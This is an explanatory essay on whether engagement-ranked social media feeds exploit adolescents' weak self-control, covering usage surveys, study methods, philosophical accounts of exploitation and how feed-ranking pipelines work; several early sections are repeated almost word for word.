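# Do engagement-optimised feeds exploit children's limited self-control? The argument and the evidence on adolescent social media use

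## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Social media apps such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube show each user a feed, a stream of posts and videos that software selects and orders for that user. Critics argue that companies use these feeds to exploit children, meaning that they take unfair advantage of a weakness for their own gain. The software predicts what will keep a person watching, and children are still developing the ability to stop. Legislators have begun to act on such arguments. *Personalization and Youth Online* (Hales and Hawkins, 2026) describes responses that range from restricting single features to banning minors from whole platforms.

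In the kind of case the critics have in mind, a 13-year-old gets into bed at ten o'clock, meaning to watch videos for ten minutes. Each time a video ends, another starts. She puts the phone down at eleven, annoyed with herself, and is tired at school the next day.

Children do describe such evenings. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, commissioned research with 40 children aged 8 to 16 who said they were spending more time online than they planned to or realised (*Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms*, 2026). One of them, a boy of 10, said he would "scroll and scroll and scroll" until lunchtime had become almost dinner time (Ofcom, *Children’s Online Experiences*, 2026). Because the researchers sought out children with this complaint, the interviews show what the experience is like but not how common it is.

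The girl's evening also doesn't show whether the ordering of the videos caused the extra fifty minutes, since any large collection of funny videos might have had the same effect. Her father might have watched for just as long on his own phone. And one tired morning may or may not make any difference over a year.

### Recommender systems, engagement and self-control

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, based on predictions about that user. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, describes the usual steps. The system collects signals, such as what the user clicked, liked or shared and how long she lingered on each item. It uses these signals to predict how likely she is to react to each new item. It then turns the predictions into a score for each item, and the scores largely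 determine the order of the feed. The system collects new signals from what she does next.

Engagement is measured behaviour on a platform, such as watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. It is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because the girl's hour adds sixty minutes of watch time whether she enjoyed it or regretted it. Platforms can also collect other signals, and the eSafety paper lists survey questions on whether a user would like more of something. A recommender can aim at something other than engagement. Hales and Hawkins give the example of an education service that tracks which lessons a pupil has completed in order to offer the next suitable exercise. A social media company uses the same underlying technique to maximise time on its app, and critics object to that goal rather than to the technique.

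Self-control is the ability to stick to a plan, or to what one would choose on reflection, when something more tempting is within reach. A person has a self-control problem when she does one thing in the moment but would have chosen another in advance or afterwards. The standard is her own, so if she planned to watch for an hour and did, she has no self-control problem, even if her mother thinks an hour is far too long. Parents and children do disagree about how long is too long. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) found that 28% of American teenagers on TikTok said they spent too much time there, while 44% of the parents of teenage users said it of their child. Ofcom likewise declined, in its interviews, to name any number of hours as too many.

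### Five statements

With these terms the claim comes apart into five statements.

1. Platforms rank feeds by predicted engagement, and this ranking raises use.
2. Part of that use is use that the person would not choose on reflection.
3. Children are less able than adults to resist.
4. Children therefore lose more unwanted time to feeds.
5. The loss leaves them worse off.

People often treat these as one proposition, but each can be true while the next is false.

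Ranking could raise use without any of that use being unwanted. With better predictions, the feed may show the girl videos she likes more, and she may watch for an hour and be glad she did, much as a reader with a good librarian reads more books.

Unwanted use could also be real but have nothing to do with childhood. If adults stay on feeds past their bedtimes just as much as children do, that is a reason to criticise feeds, but it doesn't show that they exploit children's limited self-control.

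The claim that weaker resistance leads children to lose more time needs its own evidence. A child who is bad at stopping herself can still lose less time than an adult if a parent takes the phone away at 9 p.m. or a teacher locks it in a drawer. The self-control that psychologists measure in a laboratory may also have little effect on how long anyone scrolls.

Finally, children might lose more unwanted time without suffering any measurable damage. If the fifty minutes came out of television, the girl has a fair grievance about her evening, but her sleep and her mood may be no different. (Whether wasted time is itself a way of being worse off is partly a question of values. Most of the research looks at mental health.)

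Evidence of harm cannot by itself establish that feeds exploit weak self-control, because social media could harm adolescents in ways that involve neither ranking nor self-control. Faverio and colleagues found that 27% of teenage Snapchat users had experienced at least one of three kinds of harassment there (offensive names, rumours or physical threats). If a study finds that heavy users are unhappier, such harassment may be part of the reason. A failure to find harm, meanwhile, would not disprove the first four statements.

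### How much adolescents use these platforms

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports the newest large American survey. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, questioned 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. About nine in ten used YouTube, six in ten or more used TikTok and Instagram, and 55% used Snapchat. Asked about five platforms, 36% said they were on at least one "almost constantly". These figures are all self-reported, and one teenager may use "almost constantly" to mean two hours a day while another uses it to mean eight.

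Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) is the better source for time spent. Ofcom put tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 and recorded 28 days of use for each, between October 2025 and March 2026. For those aged 15 to 17, it relied on a separate panel, run by the research company Ipsos, whose use was also measured.

| Platform | US, 13–17, use it daily (self-reported, Faverio and Sidoti) | US, 13–17, "almost constantly" (self-reported, Faverio and Sidoti) | UK, 13–14, time per user per day (measured, Ofcom) | UK, 15–17, time per user per day (measured, Ofcom) |
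|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 76% | 17% | 37 min | 1 h 29 min |
| TikTok | 61% | 21% | 34 min | 58 min |
| Instagram | 55% | 12% | 21 min | 42 min |
| Snapchat | 46% | 12% | 1 h 49 min | 45 min |

The Snapchat row is a reason to be careful with the last two columns. It would be odd if teenagers more than halved their use of Snapchat on turning 15, and Ofcom advises caution in comparing the two panels.

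## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Social media apps such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube show each user a feed, which is a stream of posts and videos that software selects and orders for that user. Critics argue that these feeds exploit children, that is, that companies take unfair advantage of a weakness for their own gain. The software predicts what will keep a person watching, and children are still developing the ability to stop. Legislators have begun to act on such arguments. *Personalization and Youth Online* (Hales and Hawkins, 2026) describes responses that range from restricting single features to banning platforms outright for minors.

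The critics have in mind cases like that of a 13-year-old who gets into bed at ten o'clock, meaning to watch videos for ten minutes. Each time a video ends, another starts. She puts the phone down at eleven, annoyed with herself, and is tired at school the next day.

Children do describe such experiences. For *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms* (2026), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, commissioned interviews with 40 children aged 8 to 16 who said they were spending more time online than they planned to or realised. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) quotes one of them, a boy of 10, saying he would "scroll and scroll and scroll" until lunchtime had become almost dinner time. The interviews illustrate the experience but not how common it is, because the researchers selected children who reported it.

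The girl's evening also doesn't show whether the order of the videos caused the extra fifty minutes or whether any large collection of funny videos would have had the same effect. Her father might have done the same with his own phone. And one tired morning may or may not make a difference over a year.

### Recommender systems, engagement and self-control

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, based on predictions about that user. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, describes the usual steps. The system collects signals, such as what the user clicked, liked or shared and how long she lingered on each item. It uses these signals to predict how likely she is to react to each new item. It then uses the predictions to score each item, and the scores largely determine the order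 of the feed. The system collects new signals from how she responds to that feed.

Engagement is measured behaviour on a platform: watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. It is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because the girl's hour adds sixty minutes of watch time whether she enjoyed it or regretted it. Platforms can collect other signals too, and the eSafety Commissioner lists survey questions on whether a user would like more of something. A recommender can also be designed for a goal other than engagement. Hales and Hawkins give the example of an education service that tracks which lessons a pupil has completed so it can offer the next suitable exercise. A social media company that wants to maximise time on its app uses the same underlying technique, and critics object to that goal rather than to the technique.

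Self-control is the ability to stick to a plan, or to what one would choose on reflection, when something more tempting is within reach. A person has a self-control problem when she does one thing in the moment but would have chosen another in advance or afterwards. She is judged by her own standard, so if she had planned to watch for an hour and did, she has no self-control problem, even if her mother thinks an hour is far too long. Ofcom took a similar approach in its interviews and declined to name any number of hours as too many. Parents and children do disagree about this. *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) found that 28% of American teenagers on TikTok said they spent too much time there, while 44% of parents said this of their teenager.

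### Five statements

With these terms the claim comes apart into five statements.

1. Platforms rank feeds by predicted engagement, and this ranking raises use.
2. Part of that use is use that the person would not choose on reflection.
3. Children are less able than adults to resist.
4. Children therefore lose more unwanted time to feeds.
5. The loss leaves them worse off.

People often treat these as one proposition, but each can be true while the next is false.

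Even if ranking raises use, the extra use may all be wanted. Better predictions may find videos that the girl likes more, and she may watch for an hour and be glad she did, much as a reader with a good librarian reads more books.

Unwanted use could also be real and have nothing to do with childhood. If adults stay up past their bedtimes using feeds as much as children do, people could still object to feeds, but not on the grounds that they exploit children's limited self-control.

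Evidence that children are less able to resist feeds is not enough to show that they lose more time to them. A child who is bad at stopping herself can still lose less time than an adult because a parent takes her phone away at nine or a teacher locks it in a drawer. The self-control that psychologists measure in a laboratory may also have little effect on how long anyone scrolls.

Finally, children might lose more unwanted time without suffering any measurable damage. If the fifty minutes came out of television, the girl has a fair grievance about her evening, but her sleep and her mood may be no different. (Whether wasted time is itself a way of being worse off is partly a question of values.)

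Evidence that social media harms adolescents cannot by itself establish that feeds exploit weak self-control, because the harm could come by a route that involves neither ranking nor self-control. Faverio and colleagues found that 27% of teenage Snapchat users had experienced at least one of three kinds of harassment there: offensive names, rumours or physical threats. If a study finds that heavy users are unhappier, such harassment may be the reason. A failure to find harm would not refute the first four statements either.

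### How much adolescents use these platforms

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) gives the newest American figures, for which the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. About nine in ten used YouTube, six in ten or more used TikTok and Instagram, and 55% used Snapchat. Some 36% said they were on at least one of five platforms "almost constantly". All of this is self-reported, and one teenager may use "almost constantly" to mean two hours a day while another uses it to mean eight.

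Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) is the better source for time spent. Between October 2025 and March 2026, tracking software on phones, tablets and computers recorded 28 days of use for each of 701 British children aged 8 to 14. For those aged 15 to 17, Ofcom used a separate panel that the research company Ipsos tracks in a similar way. The table shows the American percentages beside the British times.

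| Platform | US, 13–17: use it daily (self-reported) | US, 13–17: "almost constantly" (self-reported) | UK, 13–14: time per user per day (measured) | UK, 15–17: time per user per day (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 76% | 17% | 37 min | 1 h 29 min |
| TikTok | 61% | 21% | 34 min | 58 min |
| Instagram | 55% | 12% | 21 min | 42 min |
| Snapchat | 46% | 12% | 1 h 49 min | 45 min |

The last two columns may not be directly comparable. The Snapchat row would imply that teenagers more than halve their use of it on turning 15, which would be odd, and Ofcom advises caution in comparing the two panels.

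Children's own estimates of their time on social media are higher than the tracked figures. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026), nearly 10,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales gave estimates averaging 4.3 hours a day, rising from 3.8 hours at age 13 to 4.8 at 17. Ofcom's trackers recorded 2 hours 38 minutes a day on social media and video-sharing services among 13- and 14-year-olds. Part of the gap arises because the trackers did not cover televisions or games consoles, and most children had only one device in the study. Adding this age group's 15 minutes a day on WhatsApp and 25 minutes of YouTube on a television brings the total to 3 hours 18 minutes, still half an hour less than the 13-year-olds reported. Untracked second devices might account for the rest, or the children may have overestimated.

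Average usage figures are misleading because use varies so much. Among 8- to 14-year-olds who visited social media and video services, the heaviest quarter of users spent 3 hours 57 minutes a day on them and the lightest quarter spent 15 minutes.

These figures also show why evidence about "screen time" bears on only some of the five statements. The 13- and 14-year-olds spent 4 hours 19 minutes a day online, including 1 hour 13 minutes on Snapchat, averaged over users and non-users, and 27 minutes on TikTok. But Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that children used TikTok and Instagram mainly for scrolling and short videos, and Snapchat and WhatsApp for communication. Similarly, in the American survey, 57% of teenage Snapchat users message people on it every day, compared with 24% of TikTok users. A total for screen time therefore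 combines chatting with friends, watching ranked video, playing games and doing homework.

Time online is also not a proxy for weak self-control. The average rises from 2 hours 53 minutes a day at ages 8 and 9 to 6 hours 20 minutes at ages 15 to 17, even though most children get better at stopping themselves over those years. Greater freedom and access probably explain much of the rise. Phone ownership, for example, rises from 56% of 10-year-olds to 83% of 11-year-olds.

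A count of hours is poor evidence on the first four statements because it does not show whether ranking caused the hours, whether the child wanted them, or whether an adult would have stopped sooner. A link between screen time and depression bears on the fifth statement, but only loosely, because screen time includes both wanted and unwanted use.

### How to read the studies

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two things rise and fall together. Height and shoe size, for example, have a strong positive correlation. Suppose that among 1,000 teenagers, those who use social media more tend to report lower mood, with a correlation of −0.1. Squaring that figure gives 0.01, which means that 1% of the variation in mood is associated with differences in use. The correlation doesn't show what causes this association. Social media use may lower mood, low mood may lead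 teenagers to use social media more, or trouble at home may both lower their mood and increase their use.

Researchers measure mood on different scales, so they compare results by converting them into standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread. If scores on a mood questionnaire average 70 with an SD of 15, and teenagers who give up an app end up 1.5 points higher than those who keep it, the effect is 0.1 SD. That would move a teenager in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution from the 50th percentile to the 54th, a change she might well not notice. An effect of this size can still matter across a population. If everyone's mood fell by 0.1 SD, the share below the original cutoff for the worst 10% would rise to nearly 12%. Both descriptions are accurate, and people on opposite sides of the debate tend to choose different ones.

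A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate that comes from studying a sample. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The Pew survey has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so its finding that 21% of teenagers are on TikTok almost constantly is compatible with a true figure of roughly 18% to 24%. Smaller groups give wider intervals, and Faverio and colleagues report a margin of 10.2 points for the 172 Black Snapchat users in the sample. If a study estimated the benefit of quitting at 0.1 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25, the result would be compatible with no benefit as well as with a useful one.

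A between-person comparison compares different people with each other, while a within-person comparison follows the same people over time. Imagine that Ana uses social media for one hour a day in one week and two hours the next, and rates her mood 8 out of 10 both times. Ben goes from four hours to five and rates his mood 5 both times. The between-person comparison shows lower mood with more use, but the within-person comparison shows no change in either person's mood with the extra hour. Something else about Ben, perhaps a long-standing unhappiness, could explain why his mood is lower than Ana's. Within-person comparisons rule out stable differences like this, but not the effects of things that change from week to week. For example, a break-up could both worsen someone's mood and lead them to scroll more.

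A randomised trial deals with this by assigning exposure at random. Researchers might recruit 200 teenagers, toss a coin for each, and pay those who get heads to delete TikTok for a month. With enough people, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference in mood beyond what chance would produce is evidence that the deletion caused it. Such a trial tests only the effect of what the researchers changed. Deleting the app removes the ranking, the videos and the messages from friends all at once, so to learn what ranking does, they would have to leave the app in place and change only the order of the feed. The teenagers also know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect their answers.

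Another limit of trials that assign individuals to quit is that they don't measure what happens when a whole group quits together. A girl who quits while her friends stay on may feel left out, and she might feel quite different if they all quit too. To study group quitting, researchers often have to wait for a natural experiment, a real event that changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their mental health. For example, if a network fault cut off an app for a month in one county but not in the county next door, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep changed in each. The comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else set the two counties apart that month. If the school holidays began a week earlier in one of them, the sleep data would be hard to interpret.

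## What it means to exploit a weakness of self-control

The word "exploit" has a harmless sense and an accusing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates the harmless sense with a chess player who exploits a gap in her opponent's defence, and describes the accusing sense as taking unfair advantage of someone. Critics of feeds mean the accusing sense, so they need to show both that companies earn money from something children are bad at and that earning it this way is unfair. Philosophers disagree about what would make it unfair.

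Alan Wertheimer, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, collected sixteen definitions of the term from the literature. Some require the exploiter to harm the other person, and some require him to force her. Joel Feinberg's definition includes cases where she consents freely and is not harmed. J. L. Hill's is the closest to the complaint about feeds. It requires an exploitative offer to create or use a psychological vulnerability that disturbs a person's ability to reason effectively. Even this definition would have to be broadened somewhat to cover feeds, because a 13-year-old who watches videos until eleven may be reasoning well. She knows at half past ten that she ought to stop, but she is unable to act on that conclusion.

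### Vulnerability, gain and unfairness

Robert Goodin treats exploitation as a breach of the duty to protect the vulnerable, and holds that the duty applies whatever made them vulnerable. Hillel Steiner argues instead that one person exploits another only by gaining from an earlier injustice, such as a theft that left the victim poor enough to accept a terrible wage. The difference matters for feeds because a 13-year-old's limited self-control comes from her age, not from an injustice, so on Steiner's view a feed that profits from it would not be exploiting her. Goodin's view seems more plausible. If a girl falls off a boat by accident and a passing sailor demands her family's savings to pull her out, most people would say that he exploits her, even though no injustice caused her fall.

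Benjamin Ferguson, in *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015), objects that duties like Goodin's create a moral hazard. If the stronger party must not take advantage of the other's weakness, whatever its cause, people can take foolish risks and leave others to bear part of the loss. This is a real difficulty in the case of gamblers, but it has little force here because children's limited self-control comes from their age, not from risks they chose to take.

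The exploiter must also gain something, which separates exploitation from other wrongs. Wertheimer contrasts the verbal abuse of medical students, from which nobody profits, with the long hours and low pay of medical interns, from which hospitals plausibly do. The gain also has to come through the vulnerability. One way to check this is to imagine the same girl with the self-control of a steady adult and nothing else changed. If she would still have watched for an hour because she liked the videos, the company gained that hour through her taste in videos. If she would have stopped at ten past ten, it gained the other fifty minutes through her weakness.

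Profiting from someone's vulnerability is not enough to make an act exploitative. A surgeon who performs a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee profits from the patient's desperate position without exploiting the patient. An app that cheers up a bored child and shows her a few advertisements similarly profits from her boredom without exploiting her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer's test of fairness is the price that a thing would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where both sides are well informed and neither takes special advantage of the other's weak judgement or bad situation. The child gives a free feed her time rather than money, so the test becomes how much time she would give it if she understood how it worked and could stop when she meant to. She would probably still give some, because watching some advertisements is a fair return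 for the videos.

### Whether anyone has to intend it

A recommender trained to predict watch time may use a weakness that nobody at the company had in mind. Suppose a 13-year-old skips most videos in the afternoon but watches one short clip after another when she is tired, after 10:30 at night. The system will then rank short clips at the top of her feed at that hour. It can do this without any engineer having written a rule about tired 13-year-olds or known that she was one.

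Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, suggest that the problem is more fundamental than any one platform's incentives, because it comes from inferring what people want from what they do. If so, even a company that sincerely wanted its users to be happy could build a feed they regret using.

If exploitation is simply unfair gain, such a company exploits its users by accident. Ferguson thinks this definition is too broad. Slightly unfair exchanges happen all the time, often without either side being able to tell who gained unfairly, and nobody would blame the people involved. Ferguson's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, therefore also requires that the exploiter believes, or should have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person.

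The phrase "ought to have believed" matters most for feeds. Ferguson includes it to cover slaveholders who had convinced themselves that slavery was natural despite plenty of evidence to the contrary, which they neglected. It would also cover a company that had evidence of children trying and failing to stop and chose not to look at it, even if the company never meant to target that weakness. But until the company had such evidence, or should have looked for it, its gain would be unfair without being exploitative. We have to look at companies' internal records to find out what they knew.

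### Exploitation and harm

Wertheimer considers a hardware store owner who raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during a blizzard. A customer buys one because, in that weather, a shovel is worth more than $30 to her. She is worse off than if he had charged the usual price, but better off than if the store had been shut. So if he exploits her, he does so through a sale that benefits her.

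A feed can work in the same way. Suppose that, on reflection, the girl values her first ten minutes of videos at 5 points, and that the fifty unplanned minutes leave her 4 points worse off. She ends the evening 1 point better off than if she had not used the app, but 4 points worse off than if it had let her stop at ten past ten. A trial that pays teenagers to delete the app measures only the first difference. It could find that the app does them no harm, or even some good, without refuting the complaint of exploitation, which is about the second difference.

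Harm also occurs without exploitation, as when classmates harass a boy on Snapchat. So the claim that children end up worse off is not strictly part of the charge of exploitation. It matters more for what Wertheimer called exploitation's moral weight, meaning how serious the wrong is. Taking fifty minutes from a child who still sleeps well is less serious than taking them from one who then falls asleep in class. Wertheimer distinguished moral weight from moral force, which concerns what anyone should do about the wrong, including whether the state should intervene. So a person could think that feeds exploit children and still oppose a law against it.

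### Persuasion, manipulation and addiction

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, as when a friend argues that a series is worth watching. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, defining it as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describes online manipulation as targeting and exploiting weak points in how people make decisions.

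Manipulation and exploitation often occur together, but either can occur alone. A father who secretly sets the clocks forward so that his daughter goes to bed manipulates her, but he does it for her sake and so doesn't exploit her. The man with the shovels exploits people without hiding anything from them. Likewise, an app could open every evening with a notice that it orders its videos to keep people watching as long as possible, and the girl might read the notice, believe it and still be watching at eleven.

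In *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeat an earlier review's distinction between deceptive and seductive designs. Deceptive designs, such as fake social notifications, trick the user into a false belief, while seductive designs tempt her with a short-term pleasure. The complaint about feeds and self-control is mostly about seduction, so a rule against deceiving users would not address much of it.

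Calling a design manipulative also doesn't show that it works. Klenk and Hancock (2019), replying to Susser and colleagues, argue that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology deprives people of their autonomy. The same caution applies to exploitation, since a designer may add autoplay hoping to keep children watching past their bedtimes, and the children may stop watching anyway.

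Addiction is a condition of one person, whereas exploitation is something one party does to another. A man can be addicted to running though nobody profits from it, and the girl can lose fifty minutes on a Tuesday without being addicted to anything. Evidence that few teenagers are addicted to social media would therefore not refute most of the complaint, and evidence that many are would not show who gained from it or how.

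### Five hard cases

Supermarkets put sweets beside the till, where small children wait in the queue. The shop hopes to gain from weak resistance and could easily put the sweets elsewhere. But the child has no money, so she has to persuade her father, who can say no. If he gives in, he loses only the ordinary price of a packet of sweets. The shop exploits them only to the extent that it sells sweets he would have refused in any other aisle, so this is a mild case at worst. When the girl watches videos in her bedroom, nobody is there to stop her from watching the next one.

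Novelists also try to keep people reading. In a discussion published by the think tank American Compass, one writer described writing "in ways that are designed to lure people in" and compared this with what social media companies do. A reader who is still up at two with a thriller has lost sleep because of the writer's skill, much as the girl has lost sleep because of the app designers'. But the publisher has already sold the book and earns nothing directly from the extra hours. The book also ends, and it is the same for every reader, however hard they find it to put down. An app that sold a serial by the chapter and tracked the hour at which each reader's resistance gave out would be much harder to defend.

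A casino that admits 15-year-old boys is the clearest case of the five. The odds favour the house, and the casino should know that boys of that age judge risks badly. If one of them leaves £50 ahead, the casino has gained nothing from him that night, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether an exploiter must actually profit or only intend to. It seems more sensible to judge the casino by its practice of admitting boys, which is profitable on average, than by one boy's luck. By the same reasoning, a company can't defend its feed by pointing to teenagers who spend no more time on it than they want to. The comparison overstates the critics' case in one respect, though, because the average bet leaves the gambler poorer, while plenty of videos are worth watching.

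A teenager may also enjoy a feed and later regret it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires and second-order desires, which are desires about first-order ones. At half past ten the girl wants the next video and also wishes she didn't want it. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behavioural signals that carry little information about those desires. If her regret the next morning reflects a wish she already had the night before, the company gained through her weakness.

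But regret can have other causes. People regret a good party when the alarm goes off the next morning, yet go to another the next Saturday, and the girl may feel bad only because her mother told her off. The limits she would set in advance are better evidence. If, when calm and unprompted, she would set the app to close at ten past ten the next evening, the extra minutes were probably unwanted.

A company can profit from children's weak self-control even if it ranks everyone's feed by the same rule and never looks at anyone's age. A shopkeeper who gave every customer too little change would take money only from those who couldn't count, and treating everyone alike would hardly excuse him. If children overrun their own limits by fifty minutes and adults by ten, and the company has reason to think so, it profits from the children's weakness whether or not it meant to. If adults also overrun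 by fifty minutes, children have no complaint that adults don't share.

### The case against engagement

In *Against Engagement*, the American law professors Richards and Hartzog (2024) object to more than any single feature. They want the law to treat "wrongful engagement" as a wrong in its own right, as it does fraud or nuisance. Their argument starts with the business model. When people engage more, they watch more advertisements and bring in more revenue, so a company funded by advertising always has a reason to want more of its users' time. Managers can then use engagement as a justification as well as a measurement, telling themselves that people who use a product this much must like it and that anyone who objects is being paternalistic.

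Richards and Hartzog answer that use is not neutral evidence of what people want when companies apply behavioural science, interface design and constant testing to increase it. They define the wrong as an organisation's use of data or design to affect how much people use an online service, by means that are "unfair, deceptive or abusive". The influence can be open or hidden. They want lawmakers to weigh effects at scale and over time, because harms that look trivial in one session may add up. They also favour duties of loyalty, arguing that a company has a great deal of power over a person when it builds her whole online environment and adjusts it to her responses.

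Richards and Hartzog's argument is narrower than their article's title suggests. Chen and colleagues summarise the article as saying that optimising for engagement is a form of exploitation, but Richards and Hartzog write that engagement "is not always a wrong". They say people can benefit from losing themselves in a book, a film or a video game, and from services that help them save money or learn a language. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the words "unfair, deceptive or abusive". If a feed deceives nobody, the argument depends on what counts as unfair, which is the question Wertheimer and Goodin were trying to answer.

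The critics' reply to the managers also makes only part of their case. If a feed was designed to increase use, heavy use is poor evidence that people want to spend that time on it, but this doesn't show that they don't want to. A restaurant that tests recipes on its customers and keeps the ones that sell is still serving people who want dinner. To show that a feed wrongs its users, someone has to find out which of the extra minutes they would have refused.

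### Autonomy, benefits and parents

A 15-year-old might resent this concern. She chooses her own friends and music, and an adult who treats her evening's viewing as a symptom of immaturity is not taking her choices seriously. She also needs practice to learn to manage her time, including some evenings when she manages it badly. Recommendations can also prompt people to question who they are and so help them understand themselves, as Brown points out. A boy who keeps stopping at carpentry videos may learn something about himself when his feed fills up with them.

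But the charge of exploitation rests on the girl's own standard, the plan she made at ten o'clock. A company that profits when she breaks that plan can hardly claim to be honouring her choices. The autonomy objection is stronger against remedies such as bans and curfews, which replace her judgement with an adult's. It still weakens the charge somewhat, because the plan she made at ten isn't automatically more her own than what she wants at half past ten. She may have made the plan to please her mother. Brown concludes that recommenders would serve people best if users could control them and find out why they recommend what they do.

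Personalisation also benefits young people. Hales and Hawkins point out that it helps them find information, communities and suitable lessons, and lets services filter out age-inappropriate material. They argue that children may gain more than adults from tailored material because they are still developing. Advertising also pays for many services that children use at no direct cost.

These benefits help determine whether the girl is better off with the app than without it. But the shovel benefited its buyer too, and the question was whether the owner could fairly charge $30 for it. For a feed, much depends on whether the company could have given her the benefits and still let her stop. Often this looks easy, since an app could recommend the same videos and stop at a time she picked. In other cases it may be nearly impossible, because the prediction that finds a video she loves also keeps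 her awake. The harder it is to provide the benefits while letting her stop, the weaker the claim that the company treats her unfairly.

Others would hold her parents responsible. They bought the phone, and they could keep it in the kitchen overnight. They may well be at fault, but their fault doesn't cancel the company's. A father who drops his son at a casino behaves badly, but that doesn't excuse the casino for letting the boy in. The girl has no say in how strict her parents are, so it would be odd if their leniency made it fair for the company to take more from her.

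Ferguson's moral hazard objection is stronger here than it was against Goodin, because parents who expect companies to protect their children may supervise them less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position on which others may profit, up to a limit, from trouble that people bring on themselves. A similar position seems right when parents are careless. The company doesn't have to raise the child, but there are limits to how much it may profit from her when nobody is watching her. It has a better defence if it gives parents controls that work.

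### Conditions that evidence could meet or fail

On this account, a company exploits children's limited self-control through its feed if four things are true.

1. Children are less able than adults to stop using the feed when they have decided to stop. This fails if children keep to their own limits as well as adults do.
2. The company obtains extra use through that weakness, and it is use that the children would have refused in advance. This fails if the feed takes no more unwanted time from children with weak self-control than from otherwise similar children with strong self-control. It also fails if they would have chosen the extra time anyway.
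3. The company could have taken less of this time while leaving children most of what they value in the feed. This fails if every change that reduces the unwanted time also spoils the feed, or if children who get an easy way to stop have no wish to use it. The condition is a factual stand-in for unfairness. Someone who believes that companies owe their users nothing beyond honesty will reject it, and no study could settle that disagreement.
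4. The company knew that it was gaining in this way, or had good reason to know. This fails if nothing in its data or research, or in research open to everyone, pointed to the problem. For those who think that unfair gain is enough to make exploitation, this condition decides only whether the company deserves blame.

All four could hold for 12-year-olds on one app and fail for 17-year-olds on another.

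## How feeds are tuned for engagement, and how much use the ranking causes

A company can gain from a child's weak self-control only if its feed keeps her watching longer than another feed would. Critics usually assume it does, and they are probably right. But the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, and the main trials studied adults or a platform's users in general rather than children.

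### From billions of videos to the next twenty

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms builds its feed. The app works much like TikTok and has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user receives about 400 videos, watches 120 of them for five seconds or more, and spends roughly 1.8 hours on the app. When the user opens the app or swipes down the feed, the phone sends a request to the company's servers, which starts a six-step cycle.

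1. Retrieval. The system cuts a pool of billions of videos down to several million candidates.
2. Prediction. For each candidate, it predicts how long she would watch and how likely she is to like or share the video. The predictions draw on features of the video, on context such as her location and the time of day, and on her embedding, a long list of numbers that represents her tastes as inferred from her past behaviour.
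3. Scoring. It weights the predictions and combines them into one ranking score. The company sets the weights to suit its business goals.
4. Display. It sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores to her phone.
5. Logging. It records what she does with each of them.
6. Retraining. It uses these records to update its predictions, in batches rather than instantly.

The app's logs are unusually informative because each video fills the screen. The user has to consider every video at least briefly, so even a quick swipe counts as a response. On a shopping site, a user who doesn't click on an item may never have noticed it.

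The platform earns money from advertisements in the feed, commissions on virtual gifts to live broadcasters, and commissions on products that video makers sell. All three depend heavily on how much people use the app, so Luo and colleagues call engagement its central business metric.

Other platforms may adjust the scores to avoid repetition or limit harmful content, according to the eSafety Commissioner, and can use cookies to track what users do on other websites. Most social networks start by having users choose friends or accounts to follow. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that TikTok instead starts by inferring users' interests from signals such as how long they watch each video, which leaves them with less explicit control. Users can press a "Not Interested" button, but Northeastern Global News (2026), a university news site, reports research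 showing that the button doesn't always work as advertised.

TikTok infers a user's interests quickly. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, a study of people who donated their TikTok histories to researchers, found that the app drew on users' known interests for 30% to 50% of their first thousand videos. A user who receives 400 videos a day gets through a thousand in under three days.

### The score in numbers

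In its simplest form, the ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is a prediction about one action, such as the expected number of seconds watched or the probability of a like. Each w is the number of points the company gives to that action.

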